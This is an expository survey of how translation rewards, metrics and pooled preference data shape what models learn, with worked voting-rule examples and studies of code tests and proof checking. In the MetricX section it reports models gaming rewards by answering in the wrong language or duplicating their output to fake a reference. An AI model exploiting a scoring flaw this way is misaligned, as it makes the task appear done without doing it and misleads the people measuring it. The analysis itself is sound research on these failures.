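The communicative and semantic translations tie when the criteria are weighted equally. The communicative ones score higher if naturalness counts double, and the semantic ones do if fidelity counts double. The ratings are also too rough to support fine distinctions, since two professional annotators agreed only moderately on each criterion (Kendall's tau of 0.42 to 0.49).

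A reward can also be openly designed to favor one approach to translation. *DeepTrans* (Wang, Meng and Zhou, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to produce "free translation", which adapts a text so that it reads naturally to its new audience. The model was trained on English literary sentences, most containing metaphors or similes. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each Chinese translation out of 100, and the small model earned extra points for detailed reasoning before it translated.

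Under the scoring instructions, a translation that earns 90 points should be "fluent and natural, conveying the original meaning clearly and effectively". At every level, the score depends on how easily a Chinese reader can understand the translation. In Schleiermacher's terms, translators are rewarded for leaving the reader in place and moving the author toward the reader. A translator who kept a strange English metaphor to show Chinese readers how the author thought would risk losing points.

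Many readers would welcome what DeepTrans produces. Five people fluent in both languages picked the best and worst of four systems' translations, and DeepTrans came first for fluency, accuracy and literary quality on all three test sets. But nobody asked them whether the Chinese text still felt like the work of a foreign author, so their votes aren't evidence against Schleiermacher or Venuti.

Halfway through training, the model began to write in the style of classical Chinese literature, using words that are rare in modern Chinese. Wang and colleagues infer that DeepSeek-V3 scored this style highly. GPT-4o, which they used as a separate judge, also scored these translations above the ones the model produced before reinforcement learning, but CometKiwi's scores fell.

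By the end of training the model had dropped the classical style, apparently because it had found translations that scored even higher. But when DeepSeek-V3 could give only three different marks instead of a hundred, the style grew stronger. Wang and colleagues rely on sample passages and don't report how many translations were affected. They call the style a "bias or preference" because they wanted text that modern readers could absorb easily.

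### When the score becomes the target

Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, show how badly this can go in translation. They wanted to improve models in languages with few human translations, so they needed a reward that didn't need reference translations. They used a 2024 version of MetricX, with the sign reversed so that −25 was the worst score and 0 the best.

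One of their examples is an English sentence about USA Gymnastics wanting to make sport safe for athletes. The model's task was to translate it into Chinese. Four faulty outputs all scored close to the top of the scale:

| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A fluent translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety | −2.05 |
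| A paraphrase in English | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation, given twice | −2.91 |

The last trick works because MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference. When a model writes its translation twice, the second copy can take the place of the reference, and the two match perfectly. One very small model learned to do this every time.

Rare mistakes like these can become common in training. When Liu and colleagues trained a model called LLaMAX on the MetricX score alone, the share of its output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%.

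They then added two checks. A program identifies the language of the output, and any translation in the wrong language automatically gets −25. A second program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. If P is the share of the translation's words that have a match, and R is the share of the source's words that do, the alignment score is

2PR / (P + R)

Liu and colleagues multiply the alignment score by 20 and add it to the MetricX score. Suppose a translation has fifteen words and the source has ten, all of which have a match in the translation. Then R is 1, P is two thirds and the alignment score is 0.8. The padding lowers the translation's score by 4 of the possible 20 points, much more than the differences between the MetricX scores in the table above.

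| Training reward | Output in the wrong language | Average length (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaMAX) | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 |

The language check fixed the language but left the translations too long, and the alignment check brought them close to the length of the references. People then compared the final model's translations with the original model's. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the final model's in 42% of cases and called 34% a tie. From English into Kannada, they preferred the final model's in 51% of cases and called 39% a tie. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a newer metric that Google has since entered in WMT's competition for metrics, but Liu and colleagues used the older one.

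They also had to choose the weight of 20. As they raised it from 0 to 20, a version of BLEU improved from 12.9 to 19.7, while the scores from MetricX and a relative of COMET got slightly worse. They went with BLEU, reasoning that a simple count of shared word pieces is harder to game than a metric they had just trained on. That is a fair argument, but it means they decided how literal the model should be by how closely its output resembled a single reference.

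Tuning systems to the metrics can also distort public rankings. In August 2025, WMT's organisers provisionally ranked that year's translation systems using five automatic scores. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, warns that developers had optimised some of the systems for the same metrics, which could inflate their scores. Combining several scores offers only limited protection, because trained metrics tend to agree with one another. The organisers had included language models as judges to counteract this, but some teams had trained on that kind of judge too.

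For English into Egyptian Arabic, two systems scored as follows (higher is better):

| System | CometKiwi | MetricX | XCOMET | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | −5.7 | 0.388 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | −7.6 | 0.267 | 84.5 | 79.5 |

All three trained metrics score Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, and both language models score Gemini higher. The organisers gave the five scores equal weight, which put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and Gemini eighth.

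*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse than the top systems when professional annotators judged the translations. The annotators ranked Gemini best overall, with wins in 14 language pairs. Tuning a system to the metrics would produce a gap like this, but so would a style that the metrics happen to overrate. Metrics can also be wrong when nobody has tuned a system to them, as when three metrics gave higher scores to machine translations of novels but readers more often chose the human ones.

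The organisers also used the automatic ranking to decide which systems people would judge, since they had the resources to evaluate only about 18 per language pair. For the rest, the automatic ranking was final. People may therefore never judge a system whose strengths the metrics don't measure.

### Flaws and preferences

These scores reward some outputs that are bad on every view of translation quality, such as fluent Korean when the client ordered Chinese. Such a translation fails House's comparison with the source and doesn't serve any purpose a client is likely to have. Venuti wants readers to notice that a text is foreign, but that doesn't justify giving them a language they can't read. Even someone who thinks quality is only a matter of convention can call this a flaw, because no convention allows it. An invented promise about athletes' safety is also a flaw on all these views. Developers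 can fix such flaws by measuring better, and they can tell whether a fix has worked because everyone accepts the same test.

Wang and colleagues had good reason, given their aim, to reject DeepTrans's classical Chinese, but a publisher bringing out an eighteenth-century poem might pay extra for it. Measuring how classical the style is more accurately would not settle whether either of them should want it. Better measurement also can't settle whether "speak of the devil" improves on Cao Cao, or whether one major error in a novel is worse than six minor ones. Only some views of quality share these preferences, and someone has to decide between them.

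Fixing a flaw in a score can easily introduce a preference. The alignment check catches invented clauses, but it would probably also penalize the French translator who explained that "Love passes through the stomach" was a German proverb, since the explanation matches nothing in the source. It would also penalize a subtitler who cuts a line to fit the screen, and the translation "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". A developer who adds the check to stop cheating also makes the system more literal for every user. Even the language check has exceptions, because a translator of *War and Peace* may want to leave Tolstoy's French untranslated.

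Replacing the metric with human judges doesn't remove the problem. People would spot the Korean at once, but they also have preferences, and a ranking based on their scores reflects those preferences as well as the errors they catch.

Measurement becomes useful again once somebody has decided which translation errors matter most. If a hospital decides that a wrong dose is worse than any amount of stiff prose, researchers can check whether a weight of 10 for a wrong dose ever lets a dangerous leaflet score better than a clumsy one. A publisher of novels could run the same kind of test after making a different choice, and would probably end up with a different weight.

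## What a system learns when readers' purposes are left out of the data

A hospital and a publisher can each decide which translation errors matter most to them, but developers often train one system on judgments from many kinds of reader. If the data don't record what each reader wanted the text for, the system still has to learn a single score for each translation. The standard method implicitly combines the readers' judgments by a voting rule called the Borda count, which few developers chose on purpose.

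### From comparisons to scores

Preference tuning usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which calculates the probability that a judge prefers one output to another from the difference between their scores. Each output has a single score, r, and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the model doesn't distinguish between judges, it treats any choice of the lower-scoring output as noise.

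*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or instructions. A reader's purpose fits this definition. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the learned scores rank outputs by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an output wins against the others.

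Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. At the best scores, a small change to r(A) can't improve the fit. Calculus turns this into a condition: A's average predicted chance of winning must equal the average share of comparisons it actually won.
2. Suppose r(A) is higher than r(B). Against any third output, the formula gives A a better chance than B. When A and B meet, it gives A more than half.
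3. So A's average predicted chance is higher than B's, and by step 1 its actual share of wins is higher too.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

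### Advisers and tenants

Suppose a French guide to tenants' rights has three English translations: a literal one, a free one and one in between. Of the people who compare them, 55% are advisers, who check clauses against the French and can use any version. The other 45% are tenants, who can't follow the literal version at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, the translations are worth this much to them:

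| Version | Advisers (55%) | Tenants (45%) | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 1.0 | 0 | 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.855 |
| Free | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.89 |

Suppose also that everyone always picks the version that is worth more to them. Advisers then prefer literal to middle and middle to free, while tenants have the opposite order. In every pairing, the advisers' choice wins 55% of the time:

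| Version | Wins against literal | Wins against middle | Wins against free | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Middle | 45% | – | 55% | 50% |
| Free | 45% | 45% | – | 45% |

The pooled comparisons rank the literal version first and the free one last, the reverse of the order by average worth. The data show that the advisers slightly outnumber the tenants, but not that the advisers lose very little with the free version while the tenants lose everything with the literal one.

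The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.134 for the literal version, 0 for the middle one and −0.134 for the free one. They predict that the literal version beats the middle one 53.3% of the time and the free one 56.7% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but they average 55%, as step 1 of the proof requires.

Further training can magnify these small gaps. In the standard theory, training multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(kr), where k measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a system starts out writing each version a third of the time and k is 20, it ends up writing the literal version 93% of the time.

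A system with information about who is reading can give advisers the literal version and tenants the free one. The average worth is then 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 1.0 = 1.0.

Changing the voting rule would not fix the problem with the pooled data. Many developers first reduce each pair of outputs to the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win. The literal version wins two, the middle one wins one and the free one wins none. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, selects an output, or a random mixture of outputs, that no alternative beats on average. It also picks the literal version, which beats both others.

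*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that a system which always gives the same output can't represent a lack of consensus. But a system that gave the literal version 55% of the time and the free one 45%, without knowing who was reading, would average only about 0.70 and would still give most tenants a text they can't use.

### What comparisons cannot show

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of average worth from comparisons alone. For example, suppose the three versions are worth 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 to the tenants instead of 0, 0.8 and 1.0. The tenants' order is the same, so the comparison data are identical in both cases. But the averages are now 0.8875 for the literal version, 0.855 for the middle one and 0.8225 for the free one, so the literal version is the best single choice.

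Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write that pooling builds a utility function for a "mythical" representative user. They measure the damage by dividing the best achievable average worth by the average worth the trained system delivers. In the original example, this ratio is 0.89 / 0.55, or about 1.6, for a system that gives everyone the same version. They show that if each person contributes only one comparison, every method loses some average worth on some populations.

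The model does let comparisons carry some information about how much people care, because it assumes that people choose less consistently when two options are close. Suppose readers pick the better of two versions only 62% of the time when the gap in worth is 0.1, and more reliably as the gap grows. Advisers then often pick the version that is slightly worse for them, while tenants almost never pick the literal one. The Borda counts become 57% for the free version, 56% for the middle one and 38% for the literal one, which is the right order. More consistent judges can make the pooled ranking worse. If readers pick the better version 88% of the time at the same gap, the literal version returns to first place with 51%.

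The Borda count also rewards tactical answers. If the tenants pretend to prefer the middle version to the free one, the middle version wins 72.5% of its comparisons and comes first, so they get a text worth 0.8 to them instead of 0.

The choice of candidates also affects the ranking. Suppose someone adds a copy of the free version with a comma missing, and everyone likes the copy slightly less than the original. The free version wins all its comparisons with the copy, so its Borda count rises to 63%, while the literal version stays at 55%. The free version now ranks first, though nobody has changed their mind about the original three. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such near-copies. They describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that are close to many others, but the developer still has to define how similar two outputs must be to count as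 close.

Ratings would avoid some of these problems. If readers rate how much each version is worth to them, fitting scores to those ratings recovers the average. However, *PEBS* (2026) notes that annotators use a 0–100 scale differently, so one reader's 80 may be another's 60.

### How often real judges split

Real preference data might not contain two groups with opposite wishes, as the example does. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two collections of chatbot answers that developers use to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each with four judges, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five. The judges split on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two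 judges strongly preferred opposite answers.

The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and worked out why the judges might have disagreed. One pair could have several causes, and these were among the main ones:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
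| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of expertise the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Which is better depends on whether the person is in the shop or planning for next month. Unstated purposes could therefore explain much of this table, but nobody asked the judges what purpose they had in mind. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of the same examples, they agreed only moderately.

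Some of the splitting is surely noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Four people with identical tastes who were that unsteady on every pair would split on about 59% of them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one dataset, the typical annotator scored answers to similar prompts at least 15 points apart in more than half of the pairs, though similar prompts can deserve different scores. A split between judges is therefore weak evidence of different purposes. The strong preferences in opposite directions are better evidence, since people seem steadier when they see a large difference.

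Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found a pattern that is harder to explain by individual judges being inconsistent. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, yet the groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, counting "tie" as a verdict, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Both groups' judgments still ranked the six chatbots in the same order. A developer who checked only the ranking would conclude that the choice of judges doesn't matter, but a reward model learns from the individual judgments, where the groups sometimes differed.

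A forced choice can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked chatbot answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted more than one answer. For example, Malaysia's independence can acceptably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But random judgments would have produced a similar percentage. The judges accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, at least two of them would have accepted more than one answer on about 80% of the prompts. The written reasons for each verdict are better evidence that people were applying different but sensible standards.

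### Whether reward models notice

A reward model could do less harm if it gave nearly equal scores to answers that divide people. With only two answers and unlimited judges, an even split would produce equal scores. But a real reward model has to predict a new answer's score from its text.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model gives closer scores to two answers when judges disagree about which is better. They measured the chance that the gap between scores was smaller for a contested pair than for an agreed one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. For Bradley–Terry models trained on majority votes, it was 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every judge's vote instead of the majority's made little difference. A system trained with such a reward model is rewarded about as much for taking one side of a contested question as for giving an answer everyone likes.

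Language models acting as judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, one model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs where people disagreed and 73% of the pairs where they agreed. When a request was unclear, a judge model gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but only 6.94 to answers that asked what the person meant. A translation system that asks who will read the text would presumably lose points too.

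### Recording the purpose

The most direct remedy is to record what each judge wanted. If each choice in the example were labelled "adviser" or "tenant", the data would contain no disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing opposite preferences taught reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format, and that written statements of what was preferred helped to avoid this. This finding fits the experiments in which a brief made translations suit their readers better.

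A written criterion doesn't remove all disagreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) attached criteria to each comparison and discarded 23% of its samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific. It discarded another 15% because the annotators, a small group of PhD students, still couldn't agree. Dropping those cases makes the data cleaner but also removes the ones where somebody would have had to choose between values.

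When nobody has recorded the reader's purpose, a model may be able to infer it. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley–Terry models, one for each supposed group, and uses the prompt to weight them. That could work if the prompt mentions a court hearing, but if it contains only the French guide, nothing in it distinguishes an adviser from a tenant.

### Predicting a spread of judgments

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They didn't tell the model which instruction each judge had followed. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. When they judged each answer by the low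 end of its range, one of their models cut this to 13% but lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness.

When they used that model's average score instead, it preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The benefit came from their decision to score answers cautiously. Caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but in translation it would penalise any choice that some readers love and others dislike.

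The ranges that Zhang and colleagues trained their models to predict did help find contested pairs, with scores of up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) continues this work on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. But a developer can learn from a wide range only that people differ, not who wants what. Comparisons may not even show which output has the wide range. If there were as many advisers as tenants, the literal and free versions would each win half of their comparisons, even though one is useless to half the readers and the other is worth at least 0.8 to everybody.

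### Modelling individual judges

A third approach is to learn what each person likes. *PEBS* argues that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual annotator, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few of their comparisons. This approach needs data that show which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a population, but one is not. Many datasets don't keep the link between choices and annotators, so *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels and to collect ratings as well as choices between two answers.

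Predicting individual taste is still hard. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated at only about 0.3 with people's ratings. A record of someone's taste also can't replace a brief, because an adviser who wants the literal translation of the guide at work may want the free translation when her own landlord raises the rent.

All three remedies can learn only from the options people saw. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, the data can't show who wanted which. In sets of four answers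 sampled in the usual way, an answer reflecting traditional values appeared 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. Similarly, if every candidate translation turns Cao Cao into "speak of the devil", the data can't show that some readers would rather keep the warlord.

### One text for everybody

If the housing office can print two guides, knowing the readers' purposes solves the problem. But if the lobby has room for only one notice, the advisers and tenants have to share it. The office then has to decide how much each group counts, even though it knows both groups' purposes.

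Counting every reader equally gives the free version the highest average. The office might instead give the advisers more weight, perhaps because each adviser helps many tenants:

| Weight of an adviser compared with a tenant | Literal | Middle | Free | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.55 | 0.855 | 0.89 | Free |
| Twice as much | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.86 | Middle |
| Ten times as much | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Literal |

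Any of the three can win even if nobody changes what they want. Research could inform the weights, for example by counting how many tenants each adviser helps or how many claims fail because an adviser misread a clause. It could not establish whether the office should give more weight to a tenant without an adviser than to one with an adviser.

Experts can face the same problem even when they share a broad purpose. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) finds that mental health specialists who assessed chatbot answers disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores can't resolve the disagreement. A developer could record each specialist's philosophy and let patients choose which one their chatbot follows. If a service gives every patient the same chatbot, its managers have to choose one philosophy or decide how to combine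 them.

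## Which results carry over from translation to other training

Results about voting rules carry over from translation to other training, because a voting rule works the same way whatever people are voting on. They apply to a health service choosing one clinical philosophy for its chatbot as well as to an office with room for one notice. Most findings about translation depend more on their subject. Before applying them to training on kindness or fairness, it helps to check whether scoring computer code and mathematics, which developers consider the easiest subjects to score, involves similar hidden choices.

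### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. A model writes a change to a project's code, called a patch, and a program runs tests to check whether the patch solves the problem. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

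To measure that inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. If they accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model scored 50%.

Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, flaws that better tests could catch. The maintainers rejected others because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.

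In *Research Update* (2025), METR's own staff looked more closely at 15 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only four passed the tests, and none of the 15 was ready to merge into the project. Those four all lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting problems and one did not do what the task required. The staff estimated that the four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, whereas the original developers had taken 1.3 hours per task.

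One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text without splitting an emoji. A test can check that the first three characters of "hello" come out as "hel". The model's function also checked that its inputs had the right type, which the human's did not. Those checks might be sensible caution or clutter, depending on the project's habits, and the tests don't check which.

A project can write down its rules on documentation and formatting, and these work much like a translation brief. But two maintainers can follow the same written rules and still disagree about whether a function is too long-winded, as Claire and Marc disagreed about "finalement". METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems with the models' code, since the models had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.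 METR also thinks maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes and reviews more code, much as Toury found that norms of translation change.

Tests can also be too strict. In a discussion of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. A single reference translation has the same fault. The fault seems rarer in SWE-bench Verified, where people had screened the tests. When METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Passing the tests is therefore close to a minimum requirement, but a patch that passes can still be unwelcome.

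### Proofs that a computer has checked

A program can check much more in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) says he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version appeared a few days later. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions.

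The checker accepts both versions of the proof, so anyone who just wants to rely on the theorem can use either. Someone who wants to know why the theorem is true would probably rather start with the version that is more than 200 times shorter, though short proofs can be hard to follow too.

Some researchers now ask for understanding as well as correctness. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of a leading theoretical computer science conference says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. No proof checker measures how good that explanation is, and reviewers could easily disagree about it.

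The three subjects differ in how much a program can settle:

| Subject | What a program can settle | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether every step of a proof follows | Whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant, and whether the proof explains anything |
| Code | Whether the program gives the right output for the inputs tested | Whether the code fits the project and others can maintain it |
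| Translation | Whether the output is in the right language and follows rules such as date formats | Most of the wording |

Two experts who separately wrote checkers for proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would accept the same proofs if they stated the hypothesis in the same way, whereas experts checking a French sentence need a long brief before they come close to that level of agreement.

In mathematics and code, correctness is also easier to separate from the remaining choices, such as style. A proof's elegance doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it, and tidy comments don't help a patch pass its tests. Developers know these scores don't measure style, so they can ask people about it separately. A translation metric combines accuracy and style in one number, which doesn't show how much each contributed.

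### The parts of a tuning result

When researchers report that a new kind of training raised a translation system's scores, the result depends on the training method, the reward, the judges whose opinions shaped the reward, and the texts used for training and testing. Any of these might work for another task even if the others don't.

The training method is the easiest part to reuse. Many translation developers rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It works the same way whether the answers are proofs or translations.

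Even so, the method may need adjusting. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system for 1,600 languages whose developers had trouble with standard GRPO because they had already trained the model on example translations. After such training, a model tends to write nearly the same translation every time, so the scores in a group are similar and the model has little to learn from them. The developers therefore switched to a modified version of GRPO.

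A reward is harder to reuse. *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward in which a language model scores each translation for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness, and a program combines the scores. A developer could copy that procedure for medical advice but would need new criteria. Even within translation, the cultural criterion favors one approach, which Toury called acceptability, because it scores how well the text adapts to the "expression habits of the target language".

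The right judges also depend on the task. A professional translator is a sensible person to ask whether a French sentence means the same as an English one, but skill in translation is no reason to ask them whether a chatbot should encourage a patient to confront her family.

Even within translation, the choice of texts can determine whether a result holds up. Omnilingual MT describes a model that was first trained on requests that followed a few narrow templates. The model got better at similar requests, but the improvement carried over poorly to others. Training on more varied requests produced gains that did carry over. Developers who test only on requests like the ones they trained on cannot tell whether an improvement will carry over.

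### Reward models in a second language

Human comparisons are expensive, and most are in English. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model trained on judgments in one language could improve a system that writes in another. It covered summaries in six languages and chatbot answers in three, but not translation.

In one method, the system writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. In the other, reinforcement learning changes the system itself. Both methods generally helped. In the most successful pairing of languages, people preferred the improved system's answers to the original's more than 70% of the time. English was usually a good choice for the reward model's language.

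Surprisingly, a reward model from another language sometimes worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model may arbitrarily give higher scores to certain words in its own language. A system that writes in that language can learn to overuse those words, while a system writing in another language rarely produces them. They found that word counts predicted a reward model's scores slightly better in its own language than in others, explaining an average of 65% of the variation compared with 63%. The difference is in the direction they expected but is too small to show whether their explanation is right.

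Wu and colleagues assume that an answer that is good in English is still good after translation into Spanish. They call this a weak assumption, but concede in a footnote that speakers of different languages may judge answers differently where culture matters. Their experiments don't test that possibility directly, because the judges compared the improved system with the original, and a system can win that comparison by leaving out fewer facts while still addressing strangers too casually. The experiments show that judgments in different languages have something in common, but not that English speakers' sense of politeness suits readers of Turkish.

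Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) later found a similar effect within translation. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, they used a quality metric in place of human preferences to tune a multilingual translation model on only some of its languages, and its translations improved in all of them. The improvement spread within one model, whereas Wu and colleagues moved a reward model from one system to another. Uhlig and colleagues attribute the gain to fixing a mismatch between the model's original training data and the task of translating well. Such a fix could plausibly help every language at once, but it would not teach the model each language's own rules for choosing between words like "tu" and "vous".

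### Training on idioms

Training on one kind of text can also improve translations of other kinds, at least by some measures. *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats* (Agarwal, He and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to translate Chinese and Hindi idioms into English, using about a thousand idioms per language. It tested four rewards: the translation's CometKiwi score, a penalty for similarity to a word-for-word English version of the idiom, a combination of these two, and a reward based on a reference translation.

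Scores rose by about 14 points for idioms, 8 points for ordinary text and 6 points for idioms in the language the model had not trained on. Each score is the average of five measures, adjusted to a common scale. Two of the five also served as rewards in training, and training a model on a measure usually raises its score on that measure. Agarwal and colleagues report no human ratings of the translations.

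It isn't clear that the models learned much about idioms. All four rewards raised the idiom score by similar amounts, between 13.2 and 14.6 points, though one of them only penalised literal wording. Models trained on Chinese idioms did slightly better on Hindi idioms than models trained on Hindi ones. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the approach is robust. But the models appear to be versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so part of the gain may have come from learning to reply with one clean English phrase. Researchers could test this by training the same models with the same rewards on ordinary sentences. If that produced the same gains, training on idioms would not have mattered.

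An earlier result is another reason for caution. *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that adding idioms to the training data had no measurable effect on general translation from English into French and Spanish. The study measured quality with BLEU and did not use the new rewards, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Together they show that the spread to ordinary text depends on more than the presence of idioms.

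CometKiwi is a questionable judge of idioms. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested 21 metrics and language models on pairs of translations of English sentences. For "He will finally pay you back when pigs fly", one French version had flying pigs and the other used the French idiom "quand les poules auront des dents" ("when hens have teeth").

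Most of the systems scored literal translations higher in at least some languages. The version of CometKiwi that Agarwal and colleagues used did so in all nine languages, with average scores 22% higher in French and 45% higher in Greek. Only two large versions of MetricX and one large language model consistently scored the idiomatic translations higher. Marmonier and colleagues tested translation out of English, while Agarwal and colleagues trained models to translate into it, so the bias may differ in that direction. If it doesn't, the reward was pushing the models towards the literal wording that the project was meant to correct.

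That bias is mostly a flaw, since a French reader who doesn't know the English phrase may not understand what flying pigs have to do with a debt. But Marmonier and colleagues always count the idiomatic version as better, even when a translator, like Schleiermacher, would keep an unfamiliar image on purpose.

### Preference tuning and faithful summaries

Tuning can also spread unwanted effects. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models report a document less faithfully when they disagree with it. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair have the same structure and style, and each presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models generally believe and the other contradicts it. For example, one document might say that a study confirmed a vaccine was safe, and the other that it confirmed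 the vaccine was dangerous.

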